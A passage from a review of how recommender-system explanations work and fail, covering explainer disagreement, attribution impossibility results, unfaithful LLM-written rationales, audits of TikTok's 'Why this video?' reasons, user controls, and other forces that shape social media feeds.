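Another remedy, called remove and retrain, is to train the model again without the inputs that the explanation names, so that the model is used to their absence. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) object in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that people who use post-hoc explanations often have no access to the underlying model. Retraining also produces a different model from the one that made the recommendation, and the new model may rely on different inputs.

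The best scores are also somewhat circular. SPINRec generates several candidate explanations and keeps whichever scores best on a faithfulness measure. This is legitimate for anyone who can run the model, but it partly fits the method to the test used to evaluate it. Without the sampling and selection, SPINRec's lead over DeepSHAP nearly disappears on two of the three models in the table.

### Why explainers disagree

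Two explainers can give different answers without either making a mistake. Suppose a user has liked two posts about the same marathon. Either like alone raises a prediction from 0.02 to 0.10, and both together also give 0.10. There is more than one reasonable way to divide the credit for that increase between the two likes.

| Method | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one like from the full history | 0 | 0 |
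| LIME, if each deletion halves a copy's weight | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Shapley value | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Add one like to an empty history | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The first method, leave-one-out, gives neither like any credit, because the prediction stays the same when only one is removed. The Shapley value gives each like 0.04, the average of 0.08 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. A counterfactual explanation would name both likes, since the user has to delete both to lower the prediction. All three describe the model correctly, but leave-one-out is the most likely to mislead, because a reader would naturally conclude that the marathon posts were irrelevant.

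*The Attribution Impossibility* (May 2026) proves that when inputs overlap in this way, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. A version of the proof has been checked in the proof-checking language Lean. If inputs A and B carry nearly the same information, training can produce two equally good models, one relying mostly on A and the other mostly on B. When engineers swap one model for the other, the ranking must either change, which makes it unstable, or be wrong about one of the models. Leaving A and B unranked avoids this problem but makes the ranking incomplete. A platform that retrained its model could therefore give a user a new reason for seeing the same post, even if the user's history and the quality of the predictions had stayed the same.

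Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies to learn how common disagreement between explainers is. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explainer on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen explainers disagree. Hardly any expected the numbers to match, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. The data scientists instead compared which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one pushed the prediction up or down.

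The researchers turned these habits into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* inputs that two explanations have in common:

$$\frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(E_a)\cap \mathrm{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Feature agreement is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common. A stricter measure counts an input only if it also has the same position in both lists. The study applied the measures to LIME, SHAP and four methods that use gradients, meaning how fast the output changes as an input changes. One test model was a neural network that sorted criminal defendants into high and low risk using seven inputs. Feature agreement for the top five looked fairly high there, but any two lists of five drawn from seven inputs must share at least three. Comparing the full order is therefore more informative. For 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers, the two methods ranked the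 inputs in roughly opposite orders for several defendants.

Disagreement was worse for a model that classified news articles, where every word is an input. Most pairs of explainers gave the same position to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when the inputs were large patches of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods that worked pixel by pixel had a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suspect that disagreement grows with the number of inputs and the complexity of the model. If so, explainers are likely to disagree about a feed-ranking model, whose inputs can include hundreds of actions from one user's history.

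They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explainers agree about it, and lets engineers control how much they disagree. People would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two explainers can agree and still both be misleading.

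### What an attribution leaves open

It is tempting to settle such disputes in favour of SHAP, because its attributions have an exact sum. But an exact sum does not say what will happen if the user changes something. The marathon example is the first of three invented models here:

| | Either like is enough | Each like adds a share | Both likes are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither like | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
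| A only | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| B only | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fall in prediction if the user deletes A | 0 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The Shapley values are identical in all three, so a user who knows only that like A "contributed 0.04" can't tell whether deleting that like would do nothing or undo the whole effect.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a far more general result of this kind. It covers every attribution method with two properties. The first is completeness, which means that the attributions *φ*<sub>j</sub> for an input *x* add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over a set of baseline cases *μ*:

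$$\sum_j \phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,[f(X)]$$

The second property is linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's attribution depends only on that input's function. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, the method that SPINRec adapts.

The theorem also requires that some baseline cases lie outside the range of values the question is about, and that the type of model be flexible enough to bend outside that range. Bilodeau and colleagues consider both assumptions mild, and neural networks of ordinary size meet the second.

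Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a prediction would rise or fall if a user watched slightly more cooking videos, and has only the attribution to go on. Let specificity be the chance of answering correctly when the prediction rises, and sensitivity the chance when it falls, each for the least favourable model. Then, whatever rule the engineer uses,

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

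Tossing a coin achieves a sum of exactly 1, so the attribution gives no guarantee of doing better than chance.

To see why, suppose a model's only input is the number of minutes of cooking videos a user watched last week, and one user watched 30. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the prediction at 30 minutes minus the average prediction over all users. If two models both predict 0.05 at 30 minutes and average 0.05 over all users, the attribution is zero for both. Yet one model's prediction can rise with viewing time around 30 minutes while the other's falls, as long as their predictions for people who watch much more or much less keep both averages at 0.05. The full proof builds such pairs for any local behaviour and any attribution value.

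This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for models trained on real data than for the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attributions could reveal both which direction to change an input and whether the output responded to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tables but not on the images.

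None of the eight datasets came from a recommender. The theorem as stated also requires inputs that vary continuously, so it fits watch time better than likes, which are either present or absent. The three invented models show that the same problem occurs with likes, but they don't prove that it is common in trained recommenders.

All the methods Bilodeau and colleagues tested recover the behaviour of a linear model, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. For anything else, the dependable approach is to decide on the exact question and run the model many times. In one of their examples, the question is whether a 5% change in any of ten inputs moves the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 runs are enough to catch over 90% of the real effects with no false alarms. To find the effect of a single past like, one run without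 it is enough. The theorem does not apply to a counterfactual explanation checked in this way, because such an explanation reports the result of a stated change and does not divide credit among the inputs.

### Rough explanations in the hands of people who can check them

The best argument for rough explanations is that they help an engineer decide what to test first, since nobody can test every combination of deletions in a history of several hundred items. Suppose an explainer attributes a gardening post's high rank to a user's like of a video about kitchen knives. The engineer can delete that like and run the model again. If the post drops, the cause might be a labelling error that put both items under "tools". If its rank doesn't change, the hint was wrong and the engineer has lost a few minutes.

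An explainer used to choose what to investigate only has to be much better than chance, and on film data several of them are. LXR's ranking, with results of 13% run forwards and 50% run backwards, is very useful for choosing which ten of 95 films to investigate, but it would be a poor basis for settling a complaint against a platform.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, do not object to post-hoc explanations in what they call cooperative contexts, where the people who give and receive an explanation both want the most informative one. Their main examples are debugging and scientific research.

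### When the provider would rather not say

Their objection concerns adversarial contexts, in which the two sides have opposed interests. A bank that has refused a loan would prefer an explanation that the applicant can't contest, while the applicant wants one that might show the refusal to be unfair. An explanation can help the applicant contest the decision or do better next time only if it is true. But Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision. People can summarise its mathematical function in many defensible ways, and the bank chooses the summary. The applicant can't show that this summary is false, because it is correct by the standards of the method that produced it.

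They identify four things that a provider can choose, including the explainer, its settings and the exact shape of the model. They ran four explainers on the same prediction about one person, made by a model with 12 inputs, and got plainly different charts. For example, SHAP gave the first input a large share, while a counterfactual method put the most weight on the ninth. The settings include how fast LIME's weights fall. The model's exact shape matters because two models can make nearly the same predictions and still yield different explanations.

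The fourth is the reference data, the cases that a method like SHAP compares the user with. Suppose a feed shows someone a video of a flooded street mainly because of the town they live in. The method gives the town most of the credit if it compares this person with users everywhere, but none if it compares them only with people in the same town, because they all live there. A platform that wanted to play down its use of location could report the second result without giving any incorrect numbers.

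A platform has the same freedom when inputs are redundant. If a user liked a running post and a post about a heart clinic, and either like alone would have produced the same ranking, the platform can cite only the running post in its explanation.

Earlier researchers had shown that someone can build a model to fool LIME and SHAP. Bordt and colleagues think this is unnecessary, because the ordinary choices involved in producing an explanation already give someone enough freedom to make it misleading.

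An outside examiner with access to the model could choose the explainer, the settings and the reference data, leaving the provider in control of only the model's shape. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with that much access would do better to test the decisions directly. Without it, an examiner can check only whether an explanation is consistent with the decision. They conclude that anyone unwilling to leave the provider this discretion has to rule out black-box models and require interpretable or otherwise constrained ones.

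Their examples are loans, jobs and university places, where a refusal clearly puts the two sides at odds. In a feed, the interests of the platform and the user partly align. Both want the posts to be interesting, and a platform has little reason to hide that it recommended a film because of another film. Their interests are more likely to conflict when an honest explanation would reveal that the system has inferred an illness, or has learned that the user can't stop watching a certain kind of video. Users would also most want an explanation in those cases.

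### Reasons written by language models

A language model can use a user's history and a recommended item to write a fluent sentence explaining the recommendation. If it has no access to the ranking model, it can only work out what a sensible reason would be.

Cao, Dombe and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking Accuracy*, tested such reasons at Walmart, where the task was to predict which groceries a customer would buy again. Two conventional rankers, one built from decision trees and the other a neural network, were trained on 28 readable inputs, such as how often the customer buys an item and how long ago they last bought it. Two older language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the same inputs as text but had no access to the rankers or their scores. For each item, the language models produced a score, three inputs as reasons, and a written explanation.

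To test the language model's reasons, the researchers replaced the three cited inputs with typical values and measured how much worse the rankers became. They did the same with three inputs chosen by SHAP, three chosen by integrated gradients and three chosen at random. In some settings, a different prompt led the language model to cite inputs that affected the rankers more, even though its own ranking of the groceries did not improve. The pattern varied by dataset, and the model's reasons did not consistently match those from SHAP and integrated gradients, which had access to the rankers.

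The language models were also worse at the ranking itself. On data from the grocery service Instacart, the tree-based ranker scored 0.70, GPT-4o 0.66 and Gemini 0.53 on a measure that rewards putting the right items near the top. On the other two datasets, both language models generally did worse than a list of what each customer buys most often. Cao and colleagues note that their test shows whether an input helps to predict purchases, which is different from complete faithfulness. For example, "You bought this in four of your last six orders" may be a good reason to buy milk even if the ranker relied on something else.

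Readers are poor at telling faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) found that people considered explanations plausible and convincing even when they could not have been factually right about the user's preferences or how the recommender worked. Longer explanations got better ratings from people (correlation 0.46) and from language models acting as judges (0.51). Both groups also rated explanations as more transparent when the prompt had asked for transparency.

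Papers do not always use "faithfulness" and "fidelity" to mean faithfulness to the model. *HELM* (2026), a framework for evaluating recommenders that use language models, includes an automated "faithfulness" check that compares an explanation's claims with the item's catalogue entry. Son and Bolton (2025), in *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality*, define "fidelity" as accurate information about the recommended item. By either standard, "we recommended this film because it is a thriller" can pass if the film is a thriller, even if the genre had no effect on the ranking.

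In *Towards Trustworthy LLM-Based Recommendation via Rationale Integration*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to produce recommendations and reasons together, and report that this improved the recommendations. That is evidence that the reasons are useful, but *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) warns that a useful explanation is not necessarily faithful. It tests explanations by replacing one place in a person's history with a place somebody else visited, then generating the explanation again to see whether it changes. An explanation that never changed under such swaps could hardly be describing how the history affected the recommendation.

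Language models can do well on deletion tests too. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) uses a language model to explore a set of alternative explanations instead of stopping at the first. On KuaiLive, a dataset of live-stream viewing, deleting the inputs this method ranked highest reduced prediction accuracy more than deleting those chosen by any other method tested, including dedicated attribution methods. Simply prompting a language model for an explanation did significantly worse.

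## Are the explanations that platforms show their users accurate and useful?

Platforms usually offer users a sentence or two of explanation behind a menu. On TikTok, a user opens the Share menu on a video and taps "Why this video?", and the app lists a few possible reasons. Social Media Today, a trade news site, pointed out that TikTok says only that the reasons "may include" the ones listed.

Some platforms also show users a list of interests that the system has inferred about them. Instagram's version, called Your Algorithm, lets people see and edit the topics that shape their recommendations. Instagram extended it to the main feed in June 2026, but Bell (2026) noted in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that users can't use it to ask for more posts from accounts they follow. If the ranking model works mainly from unlabeled embeddings, a listed topic such as "baking" is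 at best an approximate description of what the model uses.

The newest controls accept requests in ordinary language. In February 2026 Threads, Meta's text-based network, began letting users make requests in public posts addressed to "Dear Algo". In June it added a private version in which users choose whether a request lasts one, three or seven days, according to *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian overview of such tools. On 13 October Facebook added a chatbot prompt where users type what they want to see, both in the main feed and in Reels, the short-video section (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). When someone taps "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about it. Facebook promises that recommendations will change in real time.

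However, a typed request doesn't replace the record of a user's behaviour. In *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026), who studies news recommenders, notes that Meta combines these requests with its existing signals, and asks what happens when a request conflicts with the user's later behaviour. Trattner gives the example of someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks because a friend is being tested for it. The friend turns out to be fine, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness. The person may have finished videos about it out of fear, or to check whether they were true, and watch time alone can't reliably separate those reasons from enjoyment.

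### Where the explanations appear and what a user can check

Guo and Wei (2026), in *Behind the Feed*, catalogued the transparency cues in the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn. They define a transparency cue as any element that refers to an algorithmic decision and gives a reason or source for it, leads to more information, or lets the user act on it. They found 210 cues of 74 distinct types and sorted them by the kind of decision involved.

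| | Ranking and recommendation | Advertising | Moderation and other governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cues | 114 | 67 | 29 |
| Visible next to the content | 9% | 36% | 14% |
| Links to a history, log or public archive | 7% | 25% | 14% |
| Gives a way to contest the decision | 2% | 0% | 31% |

Explanations of ranking are the hardest to find by accident. Across all three kinds of decision, users typically needed two taps to reach a cue in a menu or information panel, four to reach one in the settings, and five to reach one in the platform's documentation. Users also have little to check ranking explanations against. Only 8 of the 114 ranking cues linked to any record, whereas a quarter of the advertising cues did, partly because platforms already maintain public ad archives.

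Even if an explanation links to the user's viewing history, the user can confirm what they watched but not that it affected the model's ranking.

Guo and Wei treat their counts as snapshots because platforms vary their interfaces by region, device and account and constantly test new versions. The counts also give a rare label the same weight as one that millions of people see every day. Guo and Wei deliberately did not assess whether the explanations were faithful.

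Some recommendations came with no explanation. *Context-Aware Visualization for Explainable AI Recommendations in Social Media* (Alkhateeb and Solaiman, 2025) reported that X explained its ads but not its choice of posts or suggested accounts. Instagram explained ads, posts and its Explore page, but not reels or suggested accounts.

### Comparing TikTok's reasons with what an account did

Outsiders can't run TikTok's ranking model on an altered history, as the deletion tests require, but they can create an account and control everything it does. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) did this in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* to test the reasons TikTok gives. They used sockpuppets, which are accounts run by software that poses as ordinary users, so they knew exactly what each account had and hadn't done.

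Some accounts didn't engage with videos at all, while others liked videos, shared them or followed people. The researchers collected the videos that TikTok recommended to these accounts, along with any explanations TikTok gave. They compared each explanation with the account's behaviour and the video's metadata. An explanation such as "You commented on similar videos" is false if the account has never commented on anything.

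TikTok gave that reason for 34% of all the videos it recommended to an account that had posted no comments. This figure covers one reason and one account, so it isn't the share of all TikTok's explanations that were false. But Mousavi and colleagues found that many explanations were incompatible with what the accounts had done.

They also found that explanations always included some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country". A reason like this can be true but explain very little, because everyone in the country could receive it. It doesn't show why TikTok chose this video for this person over thousands of other popular ones.

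The result about comments is unusually strong evidence for a test run from outside the platform. A model can't base a prediction on comments that don't exist, so the explanation was unfaithful whatever the model was doing. One guess is that the system predicted the user might comment and a template turned that prediction into a statement about the past, but confirming this would require access to TikTok's code.

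The test can't show that an explanation is faithful, though. A reason that matches the account's record passes even if the model relied on something else, so the share of unfaithful explanations could be higher than this kind of audit detects.

Sockpuppet results are also uncertain because a platform may treat sockpuppets differently from people. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier sockpuppet studies of TikTok's recommendations in January and February 2025, then used European data protection law to request the data TikTok held on their bots. The records suggested that the recommender had not used the bots' likes and follows in some of the tests. If the same thing happened in the explanation audit, TikTok might have had a good reason not to mention an account's likes. But that would not explain the false reason about comments,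 because failing to record an action would not produce a record of a comment that was never made.

The age of the audit is a bigger problem. When Mosnar and colleagues reran tests from more than three years earlier, the results had changed considerably, and some conclusions depended on which measure they chose. They borrowed some measures from the test of explanations but did not repeat it. The 34% figure describes TikTok before May 2024, when the audit came out, and TikTok may have corrected the fault since. Finding out would take a new audit, and the replication took Mosnar and colleagues about nine person-months.

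Researchers had already found similar faults in Facebook's ad explanations. In 2018, Andreou, Gummadi and colleagues recruited people to install a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw and Facebook's explanations for them. The researchers then bought ads targeted at these people. Because they had chosen the targeting criteria, they could compare Facebook's explanations with the criteria they had used. They concluded that the explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading, and that Facebook's lists of the attributes it inferred about users were often incomplete and vague.

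An advertiser knows whom it asked the platform to reach, which allows a better test of the platform's explanation than anyone outside TikTok can run on an ordinary video. The person who made an ordinary video doesn't know why the system showed it to a particular stranger.

### What users make of the explanations

An explanation can make users trust the platform more, help them understand why they saw a post, or help them change what they see next. A false explanation can easily increase trust, but it is unlikely to do the other two.

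*Exploring social media users’ experiences with algorithmic transparency cues* (Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann and colleagues, 2025), the largest of the recent user studies, surveyed 515 American adults who use social media. It asked them what explanations they found in their own feeds and collected screenshots and descriptions. Most of the explanations referred to the user's own behaviour, the behaviour of other people in their network, or sponsorship. In their written answers, respondents criticised the algorithms and wanted more transparency.

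The study used explanations from real feeds, which is a strength. But the screenshots show only what TikTok or Instagram told respondents, and the survey had no independent record of what those respondents had done. If someone had submitted TikTok's false reason about comments, the study would have counted it as another cue about the user's behaviour.

In an experiment reported in *Understanding the “Why”*, Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to read short scenarios with explanations in the style of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, and to rate the explanations for understandability, actionability, clarity, trust, satisfaction and scepticism. People who knew more about algorithms gave more favourable ratings, and this knowledge mattered more than the platform or the style of explanation. Participants were generally satisfied, but many doubted that the platforms were fully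 disclosing how their algorithms work, a doubt that seems reasonable given what the TikTok audit found.

Alam and colleagues conclude that better design won't be enough, because users need some algorithmic literacy to interpret explanations. That may be right, but people can rate a false explanation as understandable. The study's participants also judged scenarios rather than posts from their own feeds, so they had no history to compare the explanations with.

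The third study, *To Explain Or Not To Explain*, is about what people want from explanations. Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2025) interviewed 30 volunteers who used Facebook for at least two hours a day. The volunteers mostly wanted an explanation when Facebook showed them something unfamiliar, and wanted to know how it was using their personal data. They asked for short, non-technical wording and some control over both the recommendations and the explanations. They expected explanations to improve their experience of Facebook.

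But most of them had never seen such an explanation, so the interviewers asked them to imagine one. People are not very good at predicting how they will react to something new, and they presumably imagined an explanation that was true and helpful. The interviews may also be several years old, since the paper cites web pages accessed in November 2022.

People seem to agree on wanting simple, specific explanations. Alkhateeb and Solaiman surveyed 106 professionals, of whom half preferred a simple explanation and 26% wanted a detailed one. For *This is Transparency to Me*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Luria (2022) held two rounds of design sessions with 30 casual users of social media. They wanted to know what data a platform collects and infers about them, and whether they could change it. They disliked general phrases about improving the user's experience and preferred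 concrete examples, such as being told that a post appeared because they follow a certain cosmetics brand. Luria's method is meant to find out what is worth building, so it can't establish whether such explanations would leave people better informed.

None of these studies measured understanding in a way that would expose a false explanation. A researcher could expose one by showing people an explanation, asking them to predict which change in their behaviour would remove similar videos, and then making that change on a test account. Someone who believed TikTok's reason about comments would probably predict that commenting less would help, which would be impossible for an account that had never commented.

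### Whether users can change the feed

The ability to change a feed is easier to test from outside, because the result appears in the feed. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested it on TikTok with software-run accounts. Their main difficulty was finding two accounts with the same history, because otherwise a difference between their feeds could have many causes. To copy an account, they intercepted the messages in which the app reports what the account has watched, altered them to look as if they came from a new account, and sent them to TikTok again. In a check of four copies, their feeds contained about as many cooking videos as the original's.

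In the main experiments, an account first searched for a topic and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. By this stage, cooking videos made up 44.5% of the feed in the cooking run, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. For sports betting, the figures were 44.5% and 1.5%.

The researchers then made copies of a cooking account and had them react to cooking videos in different ways. Each figure below combines two accounts, with 200 videos per account.

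| Reaction to cooking videos | Share of the feed about cooking |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The button clearly worked, reducing cooking content to about the level in a feed with no history of interest in it. In 15 further runs covering cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button worked better than skipping in 10 and about as well in the other five. But TikTok puts it in the Share menu or behind a long press, where many people may never find it.

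Kaplan and colleagues mention that many TikTok users believe the button doesn't work, and the experiment may explain why. At 4.75%, a person who had asked for no more cooking would still see nine or ten cooking videos in the next 200. They might well conclude that TikTok had ignored them, even though it had removed most of the cooking videos they would otherwise have seen. Explaining what the button does would help this person more than giving another reason why a particular video was shown, because they can change the feed somewhat but don't know it.

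The experiment also bears on Trattner's question about conflicting signals. In the 15 runs, the accounts that used the button watched each video on the topic before marking it "Not Interested". Watching signalled interest and the button signalled the opposite, but the amount of material on the topic still fell. So the instruction outweighed the watching, at least while the account repeated it for every video.

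In the last phase, some accounts stopped signalling disinterest and started watching videos on the topic again. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when such an account was shown significantly more videos on the topic than a matching account that kept rejecting them. Among accounts that had only skipped videos, relapses occurred in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five sports betting runs. Accounts that had used "Not Interested" also relapsed, but less often.

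"Relapse" may be too harsh a word for some of this. The accounts had gone back to watching the videos, and most people would want a feed to respond to a renewed interest in cooking. But someone who is trying to stop gambling and watches one betting video in a weak moment probably doesn't want more of them. A system that infers wishes from behaviour can't easily tell these two people apart, which is the best argument for letting users give an instruction that stays in force until they withdraw it.

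Users would also need to know what an instruction does and how long it lasts. Only 9% of the cues in Guo and Wei's collection gave the scope or duration of their effects. Meta's page *Facebook Reels AI system* is typical. It tells users that hiding a reel helps the system show them fewer similar ones, but not how many fewer or for how long. The Threads control is more informative because it lets users choose one, three or seven days. In September, *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presented MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that lets users inspect and change its ranking.

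Kaplan and colleagues tested a button, but a typed request is harder to evaluate because the system first has to interpret it. Their method would suit Facebook's new control if researchers could copy Facebook accounts in the same way. They could use one copy to request fewer posts about an illness and then keep watching such posts, and use another to watch the same posts without making a request. The difference between the two feeds would show how much the request changed the feed despite the continued viewing, and repeating the comparison each week would show how long the effect lasted.

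## What shapes a feed besides the trained model?

The TikTok experiments measured how a button changes a feed without any access to the ranking model. Conversely, an engineer who could perfectly explain every prediction a ranking model makes could still be unable to say why a feed looks the way it does. Other parts of the system remove some posts before the model scores them and reorder the rest afterwards. The model's past output also changes what people do and post, which affects its later predictions.

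### Posts that never get a score

Meta publishes system cards, which are short descriptions of its recommender systems. One of these, *Instagram Explore AI system*, updated in June 2026, covers the page where Instagram shows people posts from accounts they don't follow.

| Stage | What it does | Posts left |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Collects posts by authors the user has engaged with, and posts similar to ones the user has engaged with | Up to 1,500 |
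| Early-stage ranking | Uses a smaller neural network to measure how well each post matches the user | 100 |
| Late-stage ranking | Predicts likes, saves and other reactions, and sets the order | The finished list |

When retrieval returns all 1,500 posts, 1,400 of them never reach the model that predicts reactions. Retrieval leaves out many more posts entirely. The flood video might be one of these if the user has never engaged with its author or with anything similar, and then there is no prediction to explain.

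Retrieval can also make an explanation of a visible post wrong. Leaving out filters and reordering, a post *p* appears in the feed when

$$p\in C(h)\quad\text{and}\quad S(h,p)\ \text{is among the top } k \text{ scores in } C(h)$$

Here *h* is the user's history, *C*(*h*) is the set of candidates that the earlier stages find from it, *S*(*h*, *p*) is the score of post *p*, and *k* is the number of places in the feed. The history appears in both conditions, but a method that explains only the ranking model changes the history only in *S*(*h*, *p*).

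Suppose a user once liked a video about bread ovens, and retrieval finds a sourdough video because of that like. The ranking model gives the sourdough video a score of 0.120, mostly because the user watches a lot of food videos. An engineer deletes the like, runs the ranking model again, gets 0.118 and concludes that the like hardly mattered. But in the running system, retrieval wouldn't have found the sourdough video without the like, so the video wouldn't have been a candidate for ranking. The engineer correctly measured how the like affected the ranking model's score, but was wrong about how it affected the feed. This problem doesn't arise with a film catalogue small enough for a model to score every title.

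Moderation filters also act outside the ranking model, and even a small demotion can greatly reduce a post's reach. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan simulated a post that spreads as people reshare it. Reducing each user's chance of seeing the post by 10% hardly changed its reach, but a 20% reduction cut its reach tenfold.

The exact percentages depend on the simulated network, but resharing has a threshold. A post keeps growing only if every 100 viewers bring in more than 100 new ones. If they bring in 120, a 10% demotion reduces that to 108 and the post still grows, but a 20% demotion reduces it to 96 and the post dies out.

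An author would have trouble noticing that a platform had suppressed a video. Narayanan cites a finding that the most viewed video on a TikTok account is, on average, 64 times as popular as the account's median video. With so much natural variation, a video that reaches few people doesn't look suspicious. The same variation sometimes leads authors to conclude wrongly that a platform has suppressed them.

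A feed may use more than one ranking model. According to Meta's *Our approach to explaining ranking*, Facebook uses one system to rank posts from friends, Pages and groups, and another to rank recommended posts, then combines the two with ads. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* covers only posts from accounts the user follows, and a separate card describes the suggested posts in the same feed. Someone who understood both models might still not know why half of their feed was suggestions.

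### Other posts, exploration and chance

An early version of Instagram's system card included a rule against showing more than three posts in a row from the same account, according to *Meta’s new ‘system cards’ make Instagram’s AI algorithm a little less mysterious* in Popular Science. Suppose one account's posts score 0.15, 0.14, 0.13 and 0.12, and the next-best post, from someone else, scores 0.10. Under the rule, the 0.10 post takes fourth place and the 0.12 post takes fifth. They change places because of the rule, not because of anything in the user's history. If the account had deleted one of its three higher-scoring posts, the 0.12 post would have come third.

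Systems also show some posts to find out whether a user likes them. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate how common this exploration is, using records of 9.2 million video views donated by 347 TikTok users. They counted a video as personalised if they could connect it to something earlier in the user's record, such as a like for a video with the same hashtag. Between 30% and 50% of a user's first thousand videos met this test.

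Hashtags give only a rough estimate, because a model can match a video to a user through embeddings when no hashtag connects them. The true share of matched videos may therefore be higher. But when a video is exploratory, the system showed it because it lacked information about the user's interest, so a list of the user's known interests would be the wrong explanation.

Two accounts can behave identically and still get different feeds. When Mosnar and colleagues ran two TikTok bots at the same time with the same instructions, the hashtags on the videos in their feeds overlapped by only 10% on average. An explanation based on behaviour would give both accounts the same reasons, so it couldn't explain the difference.

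Chance matters even more for authors, whose reach depends on what many people happen to do. Narayanan describes a simulation in which the same post spreads twice through the same network, with every user equally likely to reshare it both times. It reaches far more people in one run than in the other. He also cites a 2016 study that tried to predict retweets from a tweet's content and its author's record. The best model explained at most half of the variation and was hardly more accurate than one that ignored the content. When few people see a post, there may be no explanation beyond chance.

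### Explanations and audits that go out of date

Meta warns on its system cards that its models and their inputs change frequently. An explanation of a past ranking is still true of the model that produced it, but it may not help a user change what the current model shows them. Someone who deletes five old likes because the previous model relied on them may find that the new model relies on something else.

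Audits have the same problem. In their replication, Mosnar and colleagues tested which actions most influence TikTok's recommendations. They ran bots in pairs. In one test, both bots watched videos but only one also followed the videos' creators. Each bot scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions, which were about a day apart.

In early 2025, Mosnar and colleagues found that watching had the strongest effect on a feed, with following an account second. An audit more than three years earlier had found that following had the strongest effect, and Vombatkere and colleagues had found that liking and following were the main influences. The overlap between the feeds of matching accounts had also fallen, from 35% in the older audit to 10% in the newer one. A parent who relied on the older results might have checked which accounts a child followed, although the time the child spent on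 each video now seemed to matter more.

The algorithm may not have changed as much as this suggests. The likes and follows missing from TikTok's records of the bots were also missing for ordinary accounts that, like the bots, used only the website. Following may therefore have seemed to have little effect because TikTok didn't register it. The platform's content had also changed, with about one video in four now an ad and one in twenty a livestream, far more than in the earlier audit.

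Location seemed either to almost determine the feed or to have a moderate effect, depending on how similarity was measured. On a strict measure of hashtag overlap, American feeds were 25% to 38% similar to each other, while feeds from most of the other countries were roughly ten times less similar. On a looser measure, which counts two videos as similar if they share any hashtag, similarity was 80% to 90% among the American feeds and about 65% across most countries.

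Mosnar and colleagues want audits to run continuously, with published code, so that researchers can tell a change in the platform from a change in method. Until then, an audit's date matters when interpreting its result.

### Changing the feeds of real users

Explaining the ranking model cannot show how a feed affects people, so researchers change the feed for some users and compare them with others.

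During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023) that these users spent much less time on the platforms. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), participants with the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time per day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time than the algorithmic group.

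People with the chronological feed also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil language on Facebook. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, political polarization or other key attitudes.

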